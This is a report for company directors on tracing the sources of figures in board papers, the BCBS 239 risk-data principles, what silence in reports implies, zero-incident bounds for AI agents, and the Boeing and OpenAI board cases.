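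In *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards*, Garrepy points out that version 1.0.0 describes whole datasets. This is a weakness because a file may have 40 columns, some measured and others estimated, and a single label cannot show which are which. OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards, took over the work in 2025. According to its *Technical Committee Charter*, OASIS plans for the new version to support labels for individual tables and columns.

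The charter's target for a final standard was late 2025, but OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) still presents a draft, dated 7 May 2026, with comments due by 12 June. The committee had only eight voting members when Bobbitt called the vote on the draft in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026). Six voted yes, three of them from Cisco, two from the data company Blue Street Data and one from IBM.

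Outsiders also have little evidence of how well companies fill in the fields. In *Use cases and data source mapping*, a message to the committee, Podnar (2025) writes that the entries the Alliance's members gave it are under a non-disclosure agreement. A board should not assume that its suppliers already provide such records. It can ask management to require the main fields in new contracts, whatever happens to the draft.

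A supplier could complete every field and still sell poor data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, from two international standards organisations, adds ways to measure the quality of data for analytics and machine learning. Its second part includes measures of how complete and current the data are, and of whether they represent the population the user cares about. The insurer might calculate the share of its insured homes that have a flood score and the share of scores based on maps more than five years old. The fifth part, published in 2025, covers how a governing body, such as a board, should direct and oversee this work. The company still has to decide how good its data need to be, since scores that are adequate for a marketing campaign may be too crude for setting the insurer's reserves.

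### What a bank's board should know about its own reports

These standards describe datasets, but directors mostly see totals calculated from many datasets. Banks have the most experience with this problem. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not quickly add up their exposure to a failing company or market because the figures were in separate systems that did not match.

The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on standards for banks, responded in January 2013 with BCBS 239. It contains 14 principles, 11 for banks and three for their supervisors (Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*). They cover areas such as governance, data systems, and the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of risk reports. The largest banks had three years to comply.

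Under the provision most relevant to other companies, part of the first principle, on governance, a board should know the limitations of the risk reports it receives. In its guidance for senior managers, the 2013 document describes three types. A report may have gaps in coverage, such as a subsidiary whose figures are missing. It may have technical weaknesses, such as a poorly performing model or heavy reliance on manual work. There may also be legal obstacles, such as a country's ban on a bank sending certain data abroad. The insurer's missing weekend calls would be a gap in coverage, and its classifier's error rate would be a technical weakness.

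BCBS 239 goes further than the duty to enquire in the Star case, because it expects a bank's directors to learn about a report's weaknesses before anything looks suspicious. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter that sets no new rules, repeats that boards must remain aware of significant shortcomings and that management must keep them informed. However, the principles are not law everywhere, and supervisors, rather than shareholders, enforce them.

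The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published a guide in May 2024 on how it applies the principles. The guide makes the management body responsible for the quality of risk data and expects banks to keep lineage for individual data attributes, from initial capture to the finished report. A bank that can name only the system a figure came from would fall short of this. According to Kutler, some banks had still not addressed major shortcomings, so the ECB made fixing them one of its supervisory priorities for 2025 to 2027 and has threatened to escalate its measures against banks that fail to improve.

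### Why only two of 31 banks comply fully

Banks had until 2016 to comply with the principles, but compliance has been poor. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives the latest count, based on data from June 2022. Of the 31 globally important banks that supervisors assessed, two fully complied with all the principles, and no principle was fully met by all 31. The January 2026 newsletter gives no new count, and Kutler still used the 2023 one in April.

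The count makes the banks look worse than they are. Supervisors rated each bank on each principle from 1 to 4, where 4 meant full compliance and 3 meant only minor work remained. Most banks scored 3 or 4 across the principles, but a single 3 was enough to keep a bank out of the top group.

The lack of improvement is more worrying. Kutler reports PwC's calculation that the average rating rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of risk reports fell. The Basel Committee suggests that some of the changes may be due to tougher inspections, which find more faults, and the pandemic also exposed existing weaknesses.

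The Committee attributes the delay partly to technical problems. Banks have old systems that do not work together, staff who move figures by hand, and incomplete lineage, which makes errors harder to find. Large banks operate in many countries and keep changing their businesses, so a map of their data soon goes out of date. The Committee also blames boards and senior managers at certain banks, who paid too little attention to data problems, provided too little money, and did not make anyone clearly responsible.

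The 2023 assessment found that AI had not materially affected how banks compile risk data, and the 2026 newsletter describes adoption as still in its early stages. Banks hope that AI will help them document and maintain lineage, but many lack the good data they need to start. An ordinary company with fewer resources and no supervisor is unlikely to have better records than these banks, though it has much less to trace.

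### When a figure depends on its definition

Several of the banks also lacked a common taxonomy (an agreed set of names and definitions). Without one, two departments may both report "customers in default" when one counts people who are 30 days late and the other counts people who are 90 days late. The Delaware case *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) shows that such a difference can have serious consequences.

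Clovis, a drug company with no products yet on the market, was relying largely on a lung-cancer drug called rociletinib. The main measure of success in the drug's clinical trial was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a specified amount. Under the trial's protocol, the plan for running the trial and analysing its results, a response counted only if a later scan confirmed it. Shareholders alleged that management had counted unconfirmed responses, and that the directors knew the rule and received reports showing that management was not following it.

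The company had publicly reported response rates of about 60%. In November 2015, it announced that the confirmed rates were 28% and 34% for two doses, and its shares lost roughly 70% of their value in a day. As in Marchand, the court let the oversight claim proceed without finding that the directors had done anything wrong.

In a hypothetical trial of 100 patients, tumours shrink in 60 patients by the first scan, but only 30 of those responses last until the second. The response rate can be correctly calculated from the same scans as 60% or 30%, depending on whether a response must last until the second scan. A lineage record could list the hospital, the scanner, the date and every step of the calculation for either figure, but it would not show why the figures differ unless it also included the definition of a response and the document that set it.

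A figure's provenance includes its definition. The record should show what the company counted, what it excluded, who chose the definition and when it last changed. This is especially important with AI tools, because a manager may ask for "the response rate" without specifying which of two columns to use. The saved query shows which column the tool used.

Technical standards have begun to allow for definitions. The engineering consortium MLCommons (2026) maintains Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, and version 1.1 lets a description state what each field means and which values are valid. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from an unofficial project that implements the Alliance's standard, explains that users can add their own fields, so a company could add one for the definition.

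### Tracing one figure to its sources

In another invented example, the insurer's board has agreed to buy more reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, if expected flood losses exceed £13 million a year. An AI-drafted paper puts them at £12 million and recommends no change. A director asks where the £12 million came from, and an analyst opens the saved calculation:

- 40,000 insured homes × a 1% average chance of flooding = 400 floods a year
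- 400 floods × an average claim of £37,500 = £15 million
- £15 million less 20% for new flood defences = £12 million

The number of homes comes from the company's policy records, and the analyst confirms that it matches the premiums received. The other inputs take longer to check.

The 1% is an average of the flood scores that the insurer bought. Their provenance record shows that the supplier used maps from 2019, so the analyst asks about homes built since then. The supplier replies that there are 3,000 and that it gave each the average score for its region. If builders have been putting houses on flood plains, the 1% is too low, but nobody can tell by how much without newer maps.

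The average claim comes from a table of 2,000 flood claims, of which only 200 are real. The other 1,800 are synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. The insurer's data team generated them to test new software without exposing customers' details. Before generating them, the team removed the largest real claims, because someone might have recognised the houses. The synthetic claims therefore average about £36,700, whereas the real ones average £45,000. Someone later saved both sets in one table, and the AI tool averaged the whole table.

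A label would probably have prevented this. The *Dataset Specification* from the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and research institutions, sets rules for datasets listed in the group's public catalogue. Synthetic data need the same descriptive fields as real data, and anyone who derives a dataset from others must name all of them. Under these rules, the insurer's combined table would have needed a description that named both sets of claims.

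The 20% reduction has a footnote linking to a local council's web page, but the page does not support the claim. The 20% on the page is the council's target for a flood-defence scheme in one valley, which it expects to finish in 2029, while the insurer's homes are spread across the country. The analyst could discover this only by reading the page, because the link works and a check for broken links would not have flagged it.

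| Calculation | Expected annual losses |
|---|---|
| As in the board paper | £12.0 million |
| Real claims only, with the 20% reduction | £14.4 million |
| All claims, without the reduction | £15.0 million |
| Real claims only, without the reduction | £18.0 million |

Either correction raises the estimate above £13 million and reverses the recommendation. The trace does not establish that £18 million is right, because 200 claims are a small sample and the maps are still old. But the directors now know that the £12 million has no good basis and newer maps would be worth paying for.

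### Why a complete record does not make a figure true

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. The OASIS charter excludes misinformation labels from the standard because such judgements are "beyond provenance", and leaves those judgements to whoever uses the data.

The record may also be wrong. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) acknowledges that public provenance information can be incorrect or missing, so staff have to follow it up by hand. Jesani expects future systems to use blockchain, which makes records hard to alter. But if the supplier had wrongly dated its flood maps 2025, the blockchain would preserve the mistake.

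To test whether a figure is true, someone has to compare it with evidence that has a different origin. The insurer could check its claims table against the payments that left its bank account. Provenance helps by showing whether two sources are independent. If a consultant's report and a newspaper article both agree with the insurer's flood estimate, but all three used the same supplier's scores, the agreement does little to confirm the estimate.

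A figure with no record of its source, such as one from an old spreadsheet with no known author, may still be accurate. But nobody can check it without starting again, which is a good reason not to base a large decision on it.

### How much tracing is worth the cost

The Basel Committee describes identifying and maintaining data lineage as resource-intensive, even for banks with large data departments. If a board pack contained 500 figures and each took two hours to trace to its source, the work would take 1,000 hours. That would occupy about six people full-time for a month, until the next pack was due.

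Better records might reduce this. The OASIS charter cites IBM tests in which the time to process datasets for approval fell by 58% for other companies' data and by 62% for IBM's own. These results are encouraging but not independent, because IBM helped to write the standards. IBM also acknowledges in its case study that other changes to technology and processes contributed. And IBM was deciding which datasets its teams could use to build AI models, which is a different task from tracing a number in a board paper.

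Bobbitt advises organisations to start with datasets that are both high-risk and high-value. A board could likewise ask for a full trace of a figure only when a plausible error in it would change a decision. The £12 million estimate qualifies because it is so close to the £13 million limit. If the paper had estimated losses of £3 million, the errors that the analyst found would not have changed the decision. For less important figures, it may be enough to trace a few each year and state the known weaknesses of the rest. The Basel Committee similarly suggests that banks treat figures with more caution when the process that produced them has known flaws.

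Saving the query, the definition and the retrieved passages when the tool runs is also much less work than reconstructing them months later, when the table may have changed or the page may have disappeared. The Basel Committee recommends that banks practise producing unusual reports in good times, so that they can do it in a crisis. A board could run a similar exercise by choosing one figure without warning and asking for its sources. If the answer takes three weeks, the directors' next risk report should include that limitation.

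## What can a board infer when a report is silent?

The analyst could trace the insurer's £12 million estimate, but a director who wonders about something the board pack doesn't mention has no figure to trace. If the October pack contains no entry on wrong payments by the claims agent, there may have been no wrong payments, there may be no system that looks for them, or a manager may have left them out. What a director can conclude from the silence depends on how likely each explanation is.

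### Six causes of a gap

An event has to get through several stages before a director reads about it. A system must record it and classify it as a problem. It must be large enough to report and must not be hidden by an average. A manager has to pass it on, and the board usually must have asked for that kind of information. The table gives an example of a failure at each stage.

| Cause of the gap | Example at the insurer | How a board could find it |
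|---|---|---|
| Never measured | The weekend calls, whose recordings the contractor keeps | Compare the systems, sites and dates in the report with a full list |
| Not detected | Complaints that the classifier marks as ordinary calls | Have people check a sample of the calls it passed over |
| Below a reporting threshold | Overpayments of less than £10,000 | Ask for the number and total value of smaller items |
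| Averaged away | A high error rate on flood claims | Ask for the worst group as well as the average |
| Withheld | A fault that a manager knows about and leaves out | Ask someone with a separate source, such as internal audit |
| Never asked for | Complaints by letter | Ask what management tracks that the board never sees |

Losses at successive stages compound. The insurer's telephone system recorded 80% of September's complaints and the classifier recognised 60% of those, so together they caught only 48%. Even a perfect classifier would have raised this only to 80%.

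Reporting thresholds keep trivial matters out of the board pack, and they work well when mistakes are unrelated. But an AI agent can make the same mistake hundreds of times. If it overpays 400 customers by £900 each, the company loses £360,000, though no single overpayment reaches a £10,000 reporting threshold. Applying the threshold to the total loss from each cause would be safer.

A report may be silent because executives withheld information, as Star Entertainment's did when they did not tell the board about the misleading email to the bank. The board may also never have asked, as shareholders alleged about aircraft safety at Boeing. In other cases, even an honest manager cannot report something, such as a call, because nobody recorded it. These problems need different remedies, since better software will not make a manager disclose a fault he wants to hide.

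### How an average hides a bad result

Suppose the claims agent decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Of those claims, 500 are for floods, and the agent gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 20%. The other 9,500 claims contain the remaining 100 errors, a rate of about 1.1%. The 2% in the board paper is correct, but half of the errors fall on the 5% of customers with flood claims.

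A director can work out the highest possible error rate for a group by dividing the overall error rate by the group's share of cases. Here, 2% divided by 5% is 40%, so the error rate for flood claims could be as high as 40% without contradicting the report. For any group that makes up 2% of cases or less, the agent could be wrong every time.

Averages also make a deterioration look small. If the error rate for flood claims had doubled from 10% to 20% while the others stayed the same, the overall rate would have risen only from 1.5% to 2%.

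Splitting the figures into ever smaller groups also makes some error rates look high by chance. If management divided the 10,000 claims into 200 groups of 50, and the agent had the same 2% chance of error in all of them, three or four groups would still show an error rate of 8% or more. The board can avoid investigating these chance results by naming in advance the few groups in which a high error rate would do the most harm.

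### What "no incidents" proves

A board paper may report that an AI agent completed 10,000 runs in a quarter without an incident, where a run is one task from start to finish. Surgeons have similarly reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In response, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a simple formula from the statistician Hanley, often called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. For 10,000 runs without an incident, the upper limit is 0.03%, or three incidents per 10,000 runs.

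The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any complication. Surgeons notice when a patient dies, but a company may not notice that its agent paid the wrong person. The formula therefore also needs terms for coverage, c, which here is the share of runs that the company monitors, and detection probability, d, which is the chance that monitoring detects an incident in a monitored run.

If incidents occur at a rate r, each run has a probability of r × c × d of producing a reported incident. The probability that n runs produce no report is:

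(1 − r·c·d)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·r·c·d)

This probability falls to 5% when n·r·c·d is about 3, so the upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/(n·c·d).

Suppose the company monitors 20% of the runs and detects half of the incidents in them. It then catches one incident in ten, and the bound is 3/(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.3%, or 30 incidents in 10,000 runs. If incidents occurred at that rate, the company would report three per quarter on average and would have a 5% chance of reporting none.

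| Coverage | Detection probability | Upper bound per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 100% | 15 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 |

The bound describes the underlying rate, so it applies to future runs as well as past ones. With full coverage and perfect detection, the company knows that nothing went wrong in these 10,000 runs, but another 10,000 could still include three incidents. With the weaker monitoring, as many as 28 incidents could already have happened unnoticed.

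### When the bound is too low

The formula rests on several assumptions, and when they fail, the true bound is usually higher.

Applying the 0.3% to all 10,000 runs assumes that incidents are as likely in unmonitored runs as in monitored ones. If all 2,000 monitored runs come from one well-managed department, the 0.3% applies only to that department, and the report provides no evidence about the other 8,000. Rates can differ substantially between groups, as with the insurer's weekend calls, which were 10% of calls but 20% of complaints.

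The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and have the same incident rate. One faulty update could cause 50 incidents in an afternoon, so 10,000 runs of the same software are weaker evidence than 10,000 independent trials. If the supplier changed the model near the end of the quarter and only 800 runs came afterwards, the bound for the new model should use only those 800. It is then 0.375%, more than ten times as high.

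Another assumption is that every detected incident reaches the board. A reporting threshold or a reluctant manager reduces the number of reports just as poor detection does.

Finally, someone has to know the coverage, c, and the detection rate, d. The company can find c by counting, but it has to test d, for instance by planting 40 known faults and checking how many its monitoring finds. If the monitoring finds 20, the best estimate of d is 50%, but the true value could plausibly be between one-third and two-thirds. At one-third, the bound rises from 30 incidents to 45. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. If nobody has tested detection, d could be close to zero, in which case a report of "no incidents" sets no useful limit.

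An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using everything known about a risk, and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decisions. Suppose an old system has completed 50,000 perfectly monitored runs without an incident, and a new one has completed 1,000. The upper bounds on their incident rates are 0.6 and 30 per 10,000 runs, so the new system looks 50 times as dangerous even though neither has had an incident. If the new system is the old software installed in a second office, this comparison ignores most of what the company knows about its risk.

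*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining the bounds gives an even more pessimistic result. If harm requires both a wrong payment and a failed check, multiplying their upper bounds assumes that both are as likely as those bounds allow.

The bound is more useful for deciding whether a company has enough evidence for a claim. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes fewer than one incident per 10,000 runs, the company needs 30,000 runs without an incident, assuming its monitoring catches every incident. If its monitoring catches only one incident in ten, it needs 300,000 runs with no detected incidents.

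### Why silence can be bad news

Most of the missing incidents discussed so far are missing because of unintentional gaps in monitoring. But a manager who decides what goes into the board pack may have a motive for leaving something out, and economists have worked out what a reader should infer when something is missing.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying there were at least three. Similarly, a seller who promises at least six apples must have exactly six. Sellers therefore do best to disclose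 the true number, even when it is low.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are evenly distributed between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the others average 2.9, so those above 2.9 would rather reveal theirs too. The remaining students then average 2.45, and those above that level also reveal their grades. This continues until silence implies the lowest possible grade.

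A manager can likewise prove good news about an AI system by showing the test results. If the report leaves out results that the directors know management has, they should suspect that the results are poor.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product, provided that buyers can detect concealment. In effect, buyers must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Boards will find this condition hard to meet, because they can check a number in a report against its source but have no such source for what the report leaves out.

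Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a manager tracks 20 measures and the board's template has room for five, the board should expect to see the five most favourable. Board packs have become so long that they need page limits, but a limit works better if the directors choose the measures.

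Real readers are often less suspicious of silence than these models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told. Directors may be more experienced than these players, but they also get little feedback, because they may never learn what a board pack omitted. The Star case showed that the law does not require directors to be as suspicious as the models assume either.

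### Why some silence survives

Grossman's argument holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Management may not have tested the AI system at all, and would then have nothing to disclose.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations, as Smith presents it, is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or has bad news, so managers can hide bad news by staying silent.

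An example shows how much bad news this lets management hide. Suppose an AI system's test score is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Management has the score with probability p, and the board cannot tell whether it does. Management wants the board to think well of the system and cannot falsify the score, so it reveals the score only if it is higher than T, the board's estimate of the score when management reports nothing.

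When the board hears nothing, there are two possibilities:

- Management has no score. This happens with probability 1 − p, and the expected score is 50.
- Management has a score below T and withholds it. This happens with probability p × T/100, and the expected score is T/2.

The board's estimate is the average of 50 and T/2, weighted by these probabilities:

T = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × T/100]

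Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives:

(1 − p)(T − 50) + p·T²/200 = 0

The positive solution of this quadratic equation is:

T = 100(√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p

| Probability that management has the score | Management withholds scores below | Share of silences that hide a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

At p = 0.5, a manager with a score of 35 stays silent, and the board assumes 41. At p = 0.9, the same manager reveals the 35 because the board would assume 24 if the manager stayed silent. As p approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero, which is Grossman's result.

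Managers probably hide less than the model predicts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and that models of this kind assume they care only about the short-term share price. Real managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit, and an executive who hides a problem from the board risks being dismissed when it comes out. But legal duties do not entirely remove the temptation to hide bad news. In Dye (2013), companies that must disclose material information still weigh the pros and cons of complying, and their decisions depend partly on the legal threshold for materiality and how likely they are to be caught.

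A manager may also stay silent because reporting takes effort. If preparing and defending a paper is as unwelcome to the manager as a 10-point drop in the board's opinion, the manager withholds any score below 20, even when the board knows that the score exists. The directors should then estimate an unreported score at 10. This silence may do little harm for a minor system, and a board can reduce it by accepting a one-line result instead of a full paper.

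### What a board gains by learning what management knows

A director may find it more useful to ask first whether anyone has tested the system, because asking whether it is safe invites reassurance. The answer also changes what the board can infer from a silent report. If management has the score, p is 1, and withholding the score implies the worst result. If nobody has run the test, the board can order one.

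Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* supports this approach. In its model, investors sometimes find out whether a company has received information, but not what the information is. The more likely they are to find out, the worse news must be before the company withholds it. The model is about investors bidding for a company, but directors are better placed because they can demand an answer.

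A board could ask for a list of every test, audit and outside review that management has commissioned on its important AI systems, with dates but not results. The list is short and easy to check against invoices. If it includes a security review from August and the findings are missing from the October board pack, a director can ask about that review specifically.

Having management run more tests helps less if the board still cannot tell which tests were run. When p rises from 50% to 90% in the example, management becomes more open about middling scores, but it also has more scores it could withhold. The share of cases in which it withholds a score therefore barely changes, going from 21% to 22%. A manager might also avoid a test whose result could be embarrassing, so the board should decide for itself which tests are compulsory.

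### When nobody chose the omission

Disclosure theory assumes a sender who wants good news to reach the reader. Software that filters data has no such motive, so what directors can infer from silence depends entirely on the filter's rule. The table extends the test score example. Its last three cases assume that the system is always tested and that the directors know the rule.

| Why the board hears nothing | Best estimate of the score |
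|---|---|
| Management certainly has the score and withholds it | 0 |
| Management has the score with 50% probability and withholds low ones | 41 |
| Software loses some scores at random | 50 |
| Software discards scores below 20 as errors | 10 |
| Software sends the board only scores below 20, as alerts | 60 |

A report's silence can therefore be a good sign, a bad sign or uninformative. Silence is reassuring when an alert system works properly, but a rule that removes outliers can leave the same gap in a report as a manager who is hiding something. Directors who always assume the worst will sometimes accuse honest managers of concealment.

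In Grossman's example, a seller reveals how many apples there are because buyers would otherwise assume there were none. Directors' suspicion puts no such pressure on a filter, which discards the same records whatever they assume. Someone therefore has to read the filter's rule and test it on known cases to find out what it omits.

The distinction between people and software is not always clear, because people choose the filter and decide whether to fix it. The head of customer service may not have helped design the new classifier, but may also have been slow to ask why complaints had fallen.

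A board could count how many of the gaps that came to light over the past year had made management look better. If the gaps were unrelated and equally likely to make management look better or worse, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more out of ten made it look better. Such a pattern would not prove that anyone hid anything. The insurer's classifier, for example, made the company look better without anyone intending it, because it missed far more complaints than it wrongly added. The board would learn from the pattern which way its figures were likely to be wrong, and testing the classifier on calls with known complaints would help establish why.

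## What information was missing at Boeing, OpenAI and Cruise?

Real boards, like the imaginary insurer's, have had to ask why bad news never reached them. Boeing's directors allegedly received no regular reports on the safety of its aircraft. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in autumn 2023 because they no longer trusted what he told them. That same autumn, the driverless-taxi company Cruise briefed regulators about a crash and left out the most serious part. Nobody has reported that an AI tool wrote or summarised a misleading paper in any of these cases, but they are useful because lawsuits and investigations have revealed in unusual detail who knew what and when.

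### How the 737 MAX's flight control failed

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The software depended on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane near the nose that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A 737 MAX has two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A faulty vane could therefore start a cycle:

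1. The vane indicates that the nose is dangerously high when it is not.
2. MCAS lowers the nose for up to about nine seconds.
3. The pilots raise it again with a switch on the control column, which interrupts MCAS.
4. Five seconds after they release the switch, MCAS lowers the nose again, because the false reading has not changed.

Pilots could stop this by cutting power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, but until the first crash their manuals did not explain MCAS. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from one vane had set off MCAS repeatedly. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American ban lasted 20 months.

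### What Boeing's staff knew and what its directors received

Some Boeing employees had known about parts of this problem for years. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2017, engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two vanes gave different readings did not work on most of the new aircraft, and the company put off the repair until 2020.

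The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was also missing information. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, which could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud the following year, and prosecutors never charged the other.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for breaching their duty of oversight. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery described a board that had no regular way of getting safety information. None of its committees was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not set aside time to discuss it. Management had no procedure for reporting on safety to the directors and did so only when it chose to. The board also had no system for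 receiving employees' safety complaints.

The shareholders could argue this because they had already obtained the board's papers and minutes. The court was willing to infer that a discussion had not taken place if Boeing would normally have recorded it but produced no record. The missing record counted against Boeing, much as Grossman's buyer assumes that a silent seller has no apples. The inference is reasonable for board minutes, which exist to record what directors discussed, but it would be weaker for an informal conversation between a director and an engineer.

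The suit also covered the months between the crashes. According to the ruling, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. They then had an optional call on 23 November, nearly four weeks after the crash. Management assured them that the aircraft was safe, and in February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian crash, the board decided to delay its own investigation until the regulators had finished theirs.

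According to the D&O Diary (2021), the court accepted both kinds of oversight claim. It found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board failed to set up a system for monitoring safety before the first crash and ignored red flags after it. As in the Blue Bell and Clovis cases, the allegations were not proven, and the directors never had to answer them at trial.

The parties announced a settlement two months later, and the court approved it in February 2022. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million. After lawyers' fees, the money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The families of the people who died received none of it. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and an ombudsperson to hear concerns from certain employees. The directors admitted no wrongdoing.

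### What a safety report could have told Boeing's board

In 2016 the single vane was one design choice among thousands. Its importance is easier to see now, and few directors would have understood it then, even if somebody had told them about the vane. A board paper that described every automated system on the aircraft would have been as hard to use as Star Entertainment's board packs.

A shorter list might have worked, naming the automated systems that could push the aircraft towards the ground because of one faulty input and giving the results of tests on how quickly pilots recovered. If the list had shown MCAS with a reaction time of more than ten seconds, compared with the assumed four, a director who wasn't an engineer could have asked about it. A second list, of safety alerts that did not work on aircraft already in service, would have included the alert for disagreeing vanes.

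After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's board needed an estimate of how likely another one was. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a repair to MCAS, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of 30 to 45 years, or one every two or three years. The agency did not publish the figure at the time, but the directors could have asked Boeing's management for its own estimate. They would then have had a number to consider in February 2019, when they decided to wait for the regulators.

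### What OpenAI's former directors said they were not told

Unlike Boeing's board, which allegedly had no channel for safety information, OpenAI's board did receive information, but several directors came to doubt the chief executive, Sam Altman, who supplied much of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was a business controlled by a non-profit whose board was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and within days the company reinstated him. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, then left the board.

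On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the directors learned on Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so they could not tell how well these were working. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman began lying to other directors to get her removed after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. By then, she said, the board was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him.

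*The Optimist* (2025), a book about Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives the most specific example. In late 2022, Altman reportedly told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting.

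### How Altman and the company replied

Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI said that Altman had held the start-up fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, said that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months.

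Their reply does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the board about ChatGPT beforehand, but it helps explain why. OpenAI did not expect the product to become so popular, so an honest manager could have thought its release too minor to report, just as the insurer's overpayments of £900 fell below its reporting threshold. The claim about the safety panel is more serious because, if Hagey's account is right, the directors had received a false answer about something they were discussing at the time, which a reporting threshold could not explain.

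According to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), Altman said that he should have handled a disagreement with Toner, a former director, "with more grace and care". He did not admit to lying in that statement.

### What the law firm's review settled

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of the findings (OODA Loop, 2024). According to the summary, the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and the statement it issued that day accurately described its reasons. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports criticism that the old board had not realised that dismissing him would destabilise the company and had not let him respond to its concerns first.

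The review also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) adds that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI has cited this in response to its critics, but it does not address Toner's main complaint, which was that Altman had misled the board. A board can lose trust in its chief executive over false statements without believing that any product is dangerous.

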